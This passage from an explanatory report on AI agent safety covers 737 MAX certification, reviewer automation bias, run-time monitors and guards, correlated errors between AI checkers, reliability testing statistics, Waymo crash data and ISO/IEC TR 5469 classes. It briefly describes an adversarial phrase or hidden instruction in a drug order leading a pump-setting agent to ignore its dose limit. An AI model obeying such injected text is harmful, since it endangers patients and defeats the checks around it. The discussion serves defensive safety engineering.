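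A simulator trial with a few dozen pilots could not confirm such a figure. The lower class also exempts the manufacturer from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots in this way when it certified the 737 MAX. Two official accounts describe what followed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation.

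The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Two sensors measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the reading stayed high after a pilot had corrected the stabiliser, MCAS moved it again five seconds later.

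Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed, in line with FAA rules and guidance, that pilots would:

- readily recognise what was happening;
- counter it with the normal controls;
- immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column;
- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor.

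Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the stabiliser's control wheel turn, but did not have to deal with the other effects of a bad sensor. These include a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

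The severity class Boeing chose for an MCAS failure did not require a second sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the single-sensor design.

Some Boeing engineers had asked about both weaknesses. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Participants in a 2016 meeting discussed faulty readings and decided against a redesign, reasoning that other systems would react to the fault. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

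Boeing also had evidence on reaction times from simulator tests in 2012. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, stopped a runaway stabiliser after about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether to classify the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would react too slowly. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but Boeing could find no record that it had shared any of them with the FAA. The programme's former chief engineer said he first learned of the result while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

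The tests involved a tightening turn outside the normal range of flight, so they did not directly contradict the "major" classification. But they showed that a delay of a few seconds could lead to the loss of the aircraft, so Boeing should also have tested slow pilot reactions in normal flight.

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, when the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

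On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew encountered the same fault. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed switching off the stabiliser's motor and apparently did so. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. From the flight data, the motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

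At the permitted limits, the argument for a lower class works only if at most one crew in 10,000 fails. Two of the three crews lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few for a good estimate, but even if another hundred crews had coped with the same fault without anyone reporting it, about 2% would have failed, which is about 200 times too many.

The pilots were also not an independent safeguard, because the same bad sensor that set off MCAS produced the alarms that made the problem hard to diagnose. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. A panel of aviation authorities, whose findings the House committee cites, found no studies to support the FAA's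 guidance on pilot reaction times.

After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no breach of the rules. The committee's staff took this as a sign that the rules were flawed. That seems right for the assumptions about crews, since Boeing had largely taken them from the FAA's rules and guidance.

Following instructions from Congress in a 2020 certification law, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. Engineers should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and the flight manual should include every crew action used to justify a lower severity class. Engineers can still treat a crew response as certain once it has been checked, but regulators can now ask where a documented response time, such as four seconds,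 came from.

### People who check AI output

Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who had too many alarms, someone who reviews an AI system's work usually has none, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors were given AI-written draft replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of these errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

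If a nurse likewise caught only a third of the pump-setting agent's mistakes, review would reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.67%, which would still mean almost seven wrong settings a day. The comparison is rough, because the doctors were handling simulated messages, and a nurse might take more care over a dangerous drug. But a reviewer has little reason to stay alert when the agent is right 99% of the time.

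Experience helps, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

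Most of these radiologists could evidently read the scans, but a wrong suggestion led many of them to make the same error. A hospital could reduce this effect by having the nurse work out the dose before seeing the agent's answer. The nurse's mistakes would then be more independent of the agent's, but the hospital would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Guards around a complex component

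A guard is a device that limits what a more complex component can do. Engineers try to keep it simple enough to check thoroughly, which may be impossible for the component itself. It can take several forms:

- An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. The metal press will not run while its guard is open.
- A permission limit puts an action out of reach. The online shop can give its agent an account that cannot pay out more than $100 at a time.
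- A run-time monitor watches the component at work. If something goes outside set limits, the monitor stops the component or hands control to a safe fallback, such as a simpler controller or a person.

For the hospital's agent, the guard could be a maximum dose for each drug, stored in the pump. Suppose the agent gets one setting in 100 wrong, and the guard independently fails to stop one wrong setting in 1,000:

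1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

At 1,000 settings a day, the guard cuts the number of wrong doses that reach patients from ten a day to one every 100 days. The agent would have to be 1,000 times more reliable to achieve this without the guard. Instead, the strict requirement applies to the guard, a device that compares two numbers. Its failure rate of one in 1,000 demands is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, which industrial safety equipment can reach.

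The result depends on the guard being able to recognise every mistake. A limit of 10 milligrams an hour stops a setting of 50, but it lets through a setting of 8 for a patient who should get 2. The guard has not broken down in the second case, since the dose is within its limit. The share of mistakes that a guard can recognise is its coverage, and it quickly becomes more important than the guard's own reliability:

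| Share of mistakes the guard can recognise | Wrong settings that get through |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 90% | about 1 in 990 |
| 70% | about 1 in 330 |

With 90% coverage, even a guard that never broke down would let through one wrong setting per 1,000 entered. A better rule, such as a limit based on the patient's weight, would help the hospital far more than a more reliable chip.

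A permission limit can also reduce the harm that a failure causes. If the shop's cap halves the average cost of a wrong refund, the shop can tolerate twice as many wrong refunds for the same total loss. The cap works even if nobody detects the mistake, so such limits are useful where errors are hard to recognise.

A monitor needs a safe fallback that can start in time. Stopping is usually safe for a metal press or an email agent. It may be unsafe for a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure, where the fallback might be to continue at the last rate a nurse approved and call for help. Timing matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer that the monitor has to check before the money leaves to prevent a loss.

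Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitors of this kind for AI agents. Their strength should depend on the stakes, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and what the agent has access to, such as long-term memory or a free choice of tools. Summarising a document needs less protection than deleting records. The paper also recommends checks before and during an action, and across several steps, because no single check can catch everything.

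They also warn that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor can miss failures or overwhelm people with warnings. Suppose a monitor catches all ten of the hospital agent's daily mistakes but also flags 5% of the 990 correct settings. Nurses would get about 60 warnings a day, about 50 of them false. If they start to dismiss warnings without looking, the hospital will again be relying on inattentive reviewers. A narrower rule with fewer false alarms could stop more wrong doses, even if it recognised fewer of them.

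### Backups that make the same mistakes

A second system can also protect against failures by doing the same job or checking the first one's answers. As with the two valves on an aircraft, you can multiply their failure rates only if the failures are independent.

In software, engineers hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. If three versions voted on each answer, the other two would outvote a mistake in one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification but did not cooperate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

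The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about seven times in 10,000 tests. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test roughly 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in the worst cases eight versions failed together. Some students made the same logical mistake, while others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Most failures still affected only one version, so a vote would have helped, but much less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would suggest. The factor of ten comes from versions of one program written by one group of students, so it does not carry over to other software.

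A hospital that uses a second AI model to check its agent faces the same problem. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 settings, and the checker independently misses one mistake in 100. One wrong setting gets through. But if ten of the 100 mistakes come from ambiguous orders that mislead both models, about 11 get through. Even if the checker caught all of the other 90, ten would still get through.

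Tests of language models suggest that shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
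|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a checker may miss the agent's errors for the same reason. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a checker with a more accurate model may therefore remove some errors while making the remaining ones more similar to the agent's.

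Kim and his co-authors also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A hospital that estimated its agent's failure rate this way would fail to count the mistakes that its checker would also miss.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each. For cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, they scored how often both gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, allowing for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, and 1 is the maximum. The average score was well above 0 even for the pairs that were least alike.

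They also looked for a way to choose pairs that share fewer errors. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended questions did not help, since the average shared-error score was 0.14 for both the most similar and the least similar pairs. They then measured how much space the texts took up when compressed together. Texts with the same patterns take up less, so this captures similarities beyond meaning. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a dissimilar checker might therefore roughly halve the excess of shared errors. But this is a correlation across test questions with fixed answers, and the gain may not carry over to drug orders.

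Forecasts show even stronger links. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of events in 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging several forecasts reduces their error only as far as the errors differ:

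remaining error variance = (1 + (number of forecasters − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of forecasters

For three equally good forecasters, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 33% |
| 0.2 (typical of people) | 47% |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 85% |

Three models therefore do little better than one. The comparison with people is inexact, because it relies on other studies, and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model, but newer models do not necessarily share fewer errors, because Kim and his co-authors found more agreement among the more accurate ones.

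The hospital can test the agent and its checker together instead of guessing whether their errors are independent. People identify a set of the agent's real mistakes without the checker's help, and the hospital counts how many the checker misses. If it misses 20 out of 100, the agent's 1% failure rate falls to 0.2%, or one wrong setting in 500. Using the checker's score on ordinary orders, the hospital might have estimated one in 10,000.

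## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose the hospital tests its agent on 100 orders and finds no mistakes. An agent that gets one order in 100 wrong would still have a 37% chance of passing this test, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.37. A test with no mistakes shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. Showing that it is below a lower limit takes more tests, and the strictest targets in aviation would take more than anyone can run.

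### The rule of three

Say that an agent fails at each task with probability p, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want an agent as bad as p to have at most a 5% chance of getting through, which they call 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

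where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tasks | Time at 1,000 settings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 months |
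| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |

The last row is the pump agent's limit from the rough prices at the start, which assumed that every wrong setting kills.

Rates per hour work the same way, with hours in place of tasks. The airliner limit for a catastrophic condition is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. To show that it meets this limit, a single system would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing.

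A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails an average of once in 1,000 tasks has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tasks.

### When the agent fails once

A tester can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, the test needs:

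| Failures allowed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 10 | about 1,700 |

For any other limit p, a test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 ÷ p tasks, compared with 3 ÷ p for a test that allows none. The longer test is fairer to good agents, but they still have to do clearly better than the limit to pass, because ten failures in 1,700 tasks is a rate of only 0.6%.

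The tester has to choose the number of tasks in advance. Suppose the hospital plans 299 tasks, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473, hoping for no more failures. The extension gives an agent with a true failure rate of 1% a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Correcting the agent after the failure doesn't make the test valid either, because the correction may introduce a new mistake.

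### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets targets like one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered possible ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. An AI agent is much cheaper to copy, although the copies have to work on different tasks to add much information.

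Debugging a program until it meets the target would also take too long. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug, on 11% after two and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years at ten inputs a second. The bugs that cause the most failures turn up first, so each later bug is harder to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

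The same difficulty arises with backup programs. Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose shared mistakes make two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would probably include no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Only a test long enough to measure joint failures would reveal the error, and the engineer assumed independence to avoid such a test.

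Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than in real life. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-to-one target takes only 1.3 years. Flight controls don't meet these conditions, but many AI agents come closer to meeting them. With 1,000 copies of the pump agent each taking ten seconds per simulated order, testing would take three and a half days instead of the 82 years in the table.

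Marking the 30 million answers at a minute each would then take pharmacists half a million hours, or nearly 300 working years. The hospital could instead start from settings known to be correct and have a program write orders to match them, but the orders might then lack the ambiguities that cause mistakes on a real ward. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the general point that cheap computing allows far more simulated testing. Doubts about the simulator and the marking, rather than the number of tests, then limit how low a failure rate the hospital can claim.

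Their original paper was the other one published in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failure says about the future. For someone who starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another,

chance of no failure in the next period = length of the clean run ÷ (length of the clean run + length of the next period)

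After 1,000 clean hours, the chances are:

| Next period | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 91% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 10,000 hours | 9% |
| 1 million hours | 0.1% |

A clean run therefore gives only an even chance of another clean run of the same length. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence only in an upper limit on the failure rate. After 299 correct settings, the hospital can rule out failure rates above 1% with that confidence, but at a rate of 1% it should still expect about three mistakes in the next 299.

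Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. Another common way to represent ignorance gives a 71% chance instead of 50%. The choice between the two matters much less than the gap between the 1,000 hours tested and the millions of hours that a strict target covers.

They also calculated that, to claim a 50% chance of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test with no failures, an engineer would have to be almost that confident before the test. In one of their examples, the chance was already 46% beforehand, so the test added very little.

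### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian statistics lets testers combine what they already believe about a system's failure rate with the test results. It ordinarily requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these probabilities, most of which testers have to make up.

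Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one belief that the tester can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method then takes all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested.

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 settings. It already has some confidence that the agent is much better than that, with at most one failure in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there are only two possibilities: a good agent that fails exactly once in 100,000 settings, and a bad one that fails just over once in 10,000. Each correct setting makes the good agent slightly more probable:

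odds of the good agent = starting odds × (0.99999 ÷ 0.9999)ⁿ

The hospital needs odds of 19 to 1, which is 95%:

| Starting confidence in the good agent | Failure-free settings needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

If the hospital starts out 90% confident that the agent is the good one, it needs to test 8,300 settings, less than a third of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. If it starts at 50%, it needs about as many as the rule of three requires. One failure during the test would raise the 8,300 to about 34,000, because the bad agent is ten times as likely to fail. Early versions of the method did not cover failures during testing, because they dealt with equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where any failure would be serious. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to driverless cars, which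 do sometimes fail.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a guide from 2021, suggests that the method could make road testing feasible where confidence is already fairly high. That confidence could come from careful development, and Littlewood and Strigini gave a formula for how much confidence a developer's record justifies. If all of n earlier products met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To justify 90% confidence, the hospital would need eight earlier agents, built in the same way, that each had a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 settings. Showing this would have taken about 300,000 failure-free settings for each agent.

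Gradual expansion is a more practical use of the same reasoning. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", where a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free experience builds up. In the table of clean runs, the chance of completing the next stage without a failure is 91% if each stage is a tenth as long as all the experience before it. Expanding gradually limits the harm at each stage, but some of the testing happens on the public.

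### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the system stays the same, and each of these assumptions is hard to meet with AI models.

The calculation assumes that test runs are independent, but they may not be. Suppose the hospital tests 300 orders, but 30 doctors wrote ten each, and the agent either understands a doctor's style or does not. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out failure rates above about 10%, not 1%. Running the same 30 tasks ten times each has a similar effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the independence assumption and adds a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. This makes the calculation more realistic, but the tester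 then has to learn about both unknowns.

New tasks limit how low a failure rate a tester can claim. If one order in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test, such as a drug that the hospital has just introduced, the agent might fail on all of them. Its failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, even after a million perfect test settings. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict the failure rate in another. The tester can claim a lower rate if the hospital makes the agent refuse unfamiliar drugs and the agent recognises them.

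Updates limit how much evidence can accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* holds that reliability tests count only for the version tested. If the supplier changes the model every month, a ward with 1,000 settings a day gets about 30,000 settings per version, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With weekly updates, the best possible claim is about 1 in 2,300. Researchers can carry evidence across a change if they can assume that it made the system no worse. That assumption may be reasonable for a small correction to a conventional program, but it is much harder to justify for a retrained language model, whose behaviour can shift on tasks that nobody meant to change.

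Deliberate attack is the worst case because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one order in a billion contains, by chance, a phrase that makes the agent ignore the dose limit. Random testing would almost certainly miss the phrase, but someone who discovers it can put it in every order, raising the failure rate from one in a billion to 100%. Testers can hire people to attack the agent and count how often they succeed, but the result depends on how skilled those attackers are and how much time they have, so testers can't use the rule of three to estimate how often future attackers will succeed.

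### Driverless cars

Road traffic is the best example, because driverless cars have driven many miles and the authorities already record human crashes by severity. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule of three to deaths. American traffic then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars were no more deadly, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 275 million, without a death. They estimated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

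A decade later, one company has driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its published comparison with human drivers over the same distance works out as follows:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
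|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The categories overlap because a serious crash also counts as an injury crash. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

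There is less evidence about more serious harms. Waymo had three serious crashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate. Even 15% is far below the human rate, so the conclusion holds. But in Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, and human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. They would have had none by chance about 15% of the time, so Waymo's 100% reduction there is weak evidence that it is safer.

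Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and it doesn't report them separately. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if no deaths occurred. Their human death rate also covered all American roads, whereas Waymo compares itself with drivers on city streets and leaves out freeways.

An outside study supports the general result, though the size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the official crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate of these crashes 68% below that of human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management,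 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's later figures for the city show 90% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures can both be true because most of the crashes in the IIHS count are minor.

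The human baseline is less solid than the mileage. Its main weaknesses are:

- People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a national estimate. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.
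- The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo can therefore say that it beats the existing traffic, but a sober and attentive driver would be a harder comparison.
- The figures allow for which parts of a city the cars use, but not for the time of day. Neither side's data include much snow.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using simulations and other tests, and treats the crash record as a later check on those tests.

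### Targets within reach of testing

For safety functions, a great deal depends on whether they act on demand or continuously. These are the failure-free tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the loosest rate in each SIL:

| SIL | Functions that act on demand | Functions that act continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 demands | 34 years |
| 2 | 299 demands | 340 years |
| 3 | 2,995 demands | 3,400 years |
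| 4 | 29,956 demands | 34,000 years |

Engineers can simulate 30,000 demands on an emergency shutdown system if they can make the demands realistic. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that under British nuclear guidelines, nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a PFD below 10⁻⁴, the least strict end of SIL 4. In 2011 they objected to readers treating 10⁻⁴ as a universal limit of testing, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But requirements had become even harder to demonstrate by testing. A protection system for a planned British reactor needed a PFD of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the one at Sizewell B.

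Two of the three AI jobs are easy to test. The email agent may fail a quarter of the time, and 11 good drafts in a row would show that it does better. The shop can test for a 1% failure rate with 299 refunds. The hospital can probably test its pump agent down to one failure in 1,000 settings, and with effort to one in 10,000, but the rest of the safety has to come from elsewhere, such as the pump's dose limit.

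Testing the agent and the dose limit separately takes about as many settings as testing them together, if the dose limit is tested on mistakes the agent really makes. Supporting a claim of one wrong dose in a million would take about 3 million tests of the two together. If the agent fails once in 1,000 settings and the dose limit misses one mistake in 1,000, about 3,000 tests of each would seem to be enough. But testing the dose limit 3,000 times requires 3,000 mistakes, and the agent would need 3 million settings to make that many. The hospital could invent the mistakes instead, but it would then be testing the dose limit only against errors that somebody had already thought of.

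## How functional safety and aviation rules classify machine learning

Testing alone can't provide all the evidence for the hospital agent's safety case, so some has to come from how its developers built it. For ordinary software, DO-178C and IEC 61508 set out how to produce that evidence. Both assume that people write down what a program should do and then write code to match. In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit them. A large model has billions of parameters, and nobody can trace an individual parameter back to a requirement. Tests can run every line of the code that executes the model and still reveal little about what the model has learned.

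The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes this as a gap that developers will have to fill with "alternative safety arguments". Standards bodies and regulators have started to classify machine learning by the size of the gap and by the model's use.

### Three classes of AI technology

The main classification for industry is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that is the source of the definitions of harm and hazard given earlier. It contains guidance and examples, not requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI when the report was published, and some explicitly forbade it.

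The classes depend on whether developers can show that the technology has the properties a safety function needs:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods would make up the difference.

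A technology can move to a lower class as engineers learn how to check it. One product can also have components in different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

### Usage levels A1 to D

The other half of the scheme grades what the AI is used for:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Automatic decisions |
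|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | Possible |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, for example to diagnose faults | Not possible |
| B1 | Only in the tools that developers use to build the system | Possible in the finished function |
| B2 | Only in the tools that developers use to build the system | Not possible in the finished function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | – |
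| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | – |

Existing standards are enough for class I at every usage level. They are also enough for any class at level D, because the AI can't interfere with the safety function. Class II at levels A1 to C needs extra requirements, which developers have to work out for each application. For class III at levels A1 to C, no known set of requirements was sufficient when the report appeared. A developer with a class III model can therefore either make it class II or separate it from the safety function thoroughly enough to count as level D.

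The model must finish learning during development, except at level D. A model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

Developers find the extra requirements for class II by looking separately at how the system acquires data, learns from them and produces outputs. For each stage they choose the properties they want, the methods that could demonstrate them and the criteria for accepting the results. They then have to argue that a system that meets the criteria also meets a general test of acceptable risk, such as ALARP.

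Neither the class nor the level measures harm, so a model that protects one worker's finger and one that protects a whole town could both be class II at level A1. The scheme accounts for severity only through the SIL of the safety function, and the classification table does not show how the extra requirements should grow with the SIL. The table also makes no exception for class III in a function that needs only SIL 1.

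### A classifier, a camera and an agent

Suppose a training algorithm has looked at old records from the gas drum and produced this rule, with pressure in bar:

score = 0.6 × pressure + 4 × rise in pressure per minute

The shutdown acts when the score exceeds 10. If the pressure is steady, this happens at 16.7 bar, below the 20 bar that the drum can withstand. If the pressure is rising by 1 bar a minute, the shutdown acts earlier, at 10 bar. But if the pressure is falling by 1 bar a minute, it doesn't act until 23.3 bar, by which time the drum may have burst. An engineer can find this mistake with a line of algebra, correct it by treating any fall in pressure as zero change, and then check the rule for every possible input. The technical report allows engineers to treat such a model as class I if they have analysed and verified its parameters after training. Its usage level is A1 because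 the rule shuts the plant down by itself.

A camera system that stops the metal press when a neural network detects a hand is also level A1, but the network has millions of parameters, so algebra doesn't help. The task is narrow, though. People can label pictures of hands reliably, and the factory can fix the camera's position and the lighting. Developers can require training pictures with all the gloves that workers wear, and they can test how well the network works with oil on the lens. These measures make class II plausible if they reduce the risk enough.

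The factory could also lower the usage level by leaving the safety function to a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks a beam, and using the camera only to slow the press a little earlier. A camera failure would then make the light curtain act more often, which is the kind of indirect effect that defines level C.

The table has no entry for language-model agents, but Class III seems the best fit for the hospital's pump-setting agent. Doctors write orders in free text, so nobody can specify all the inputs. The model can also do far more than read doses, and it might follow an instruction hidden in an order. Testing can support a claim of about one failure in 1,000 settings for one version on one mix of orders, but no known method of inspecting the parameters or the training data supports a much lower rate.

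The hospital could argue for class II by narrowing the job. If doctors filled in a form with separate fields for the drug, the dose and the unit, developers could list the possible inputs and test them systematically. But an ordinary program could then do the job without a language model.

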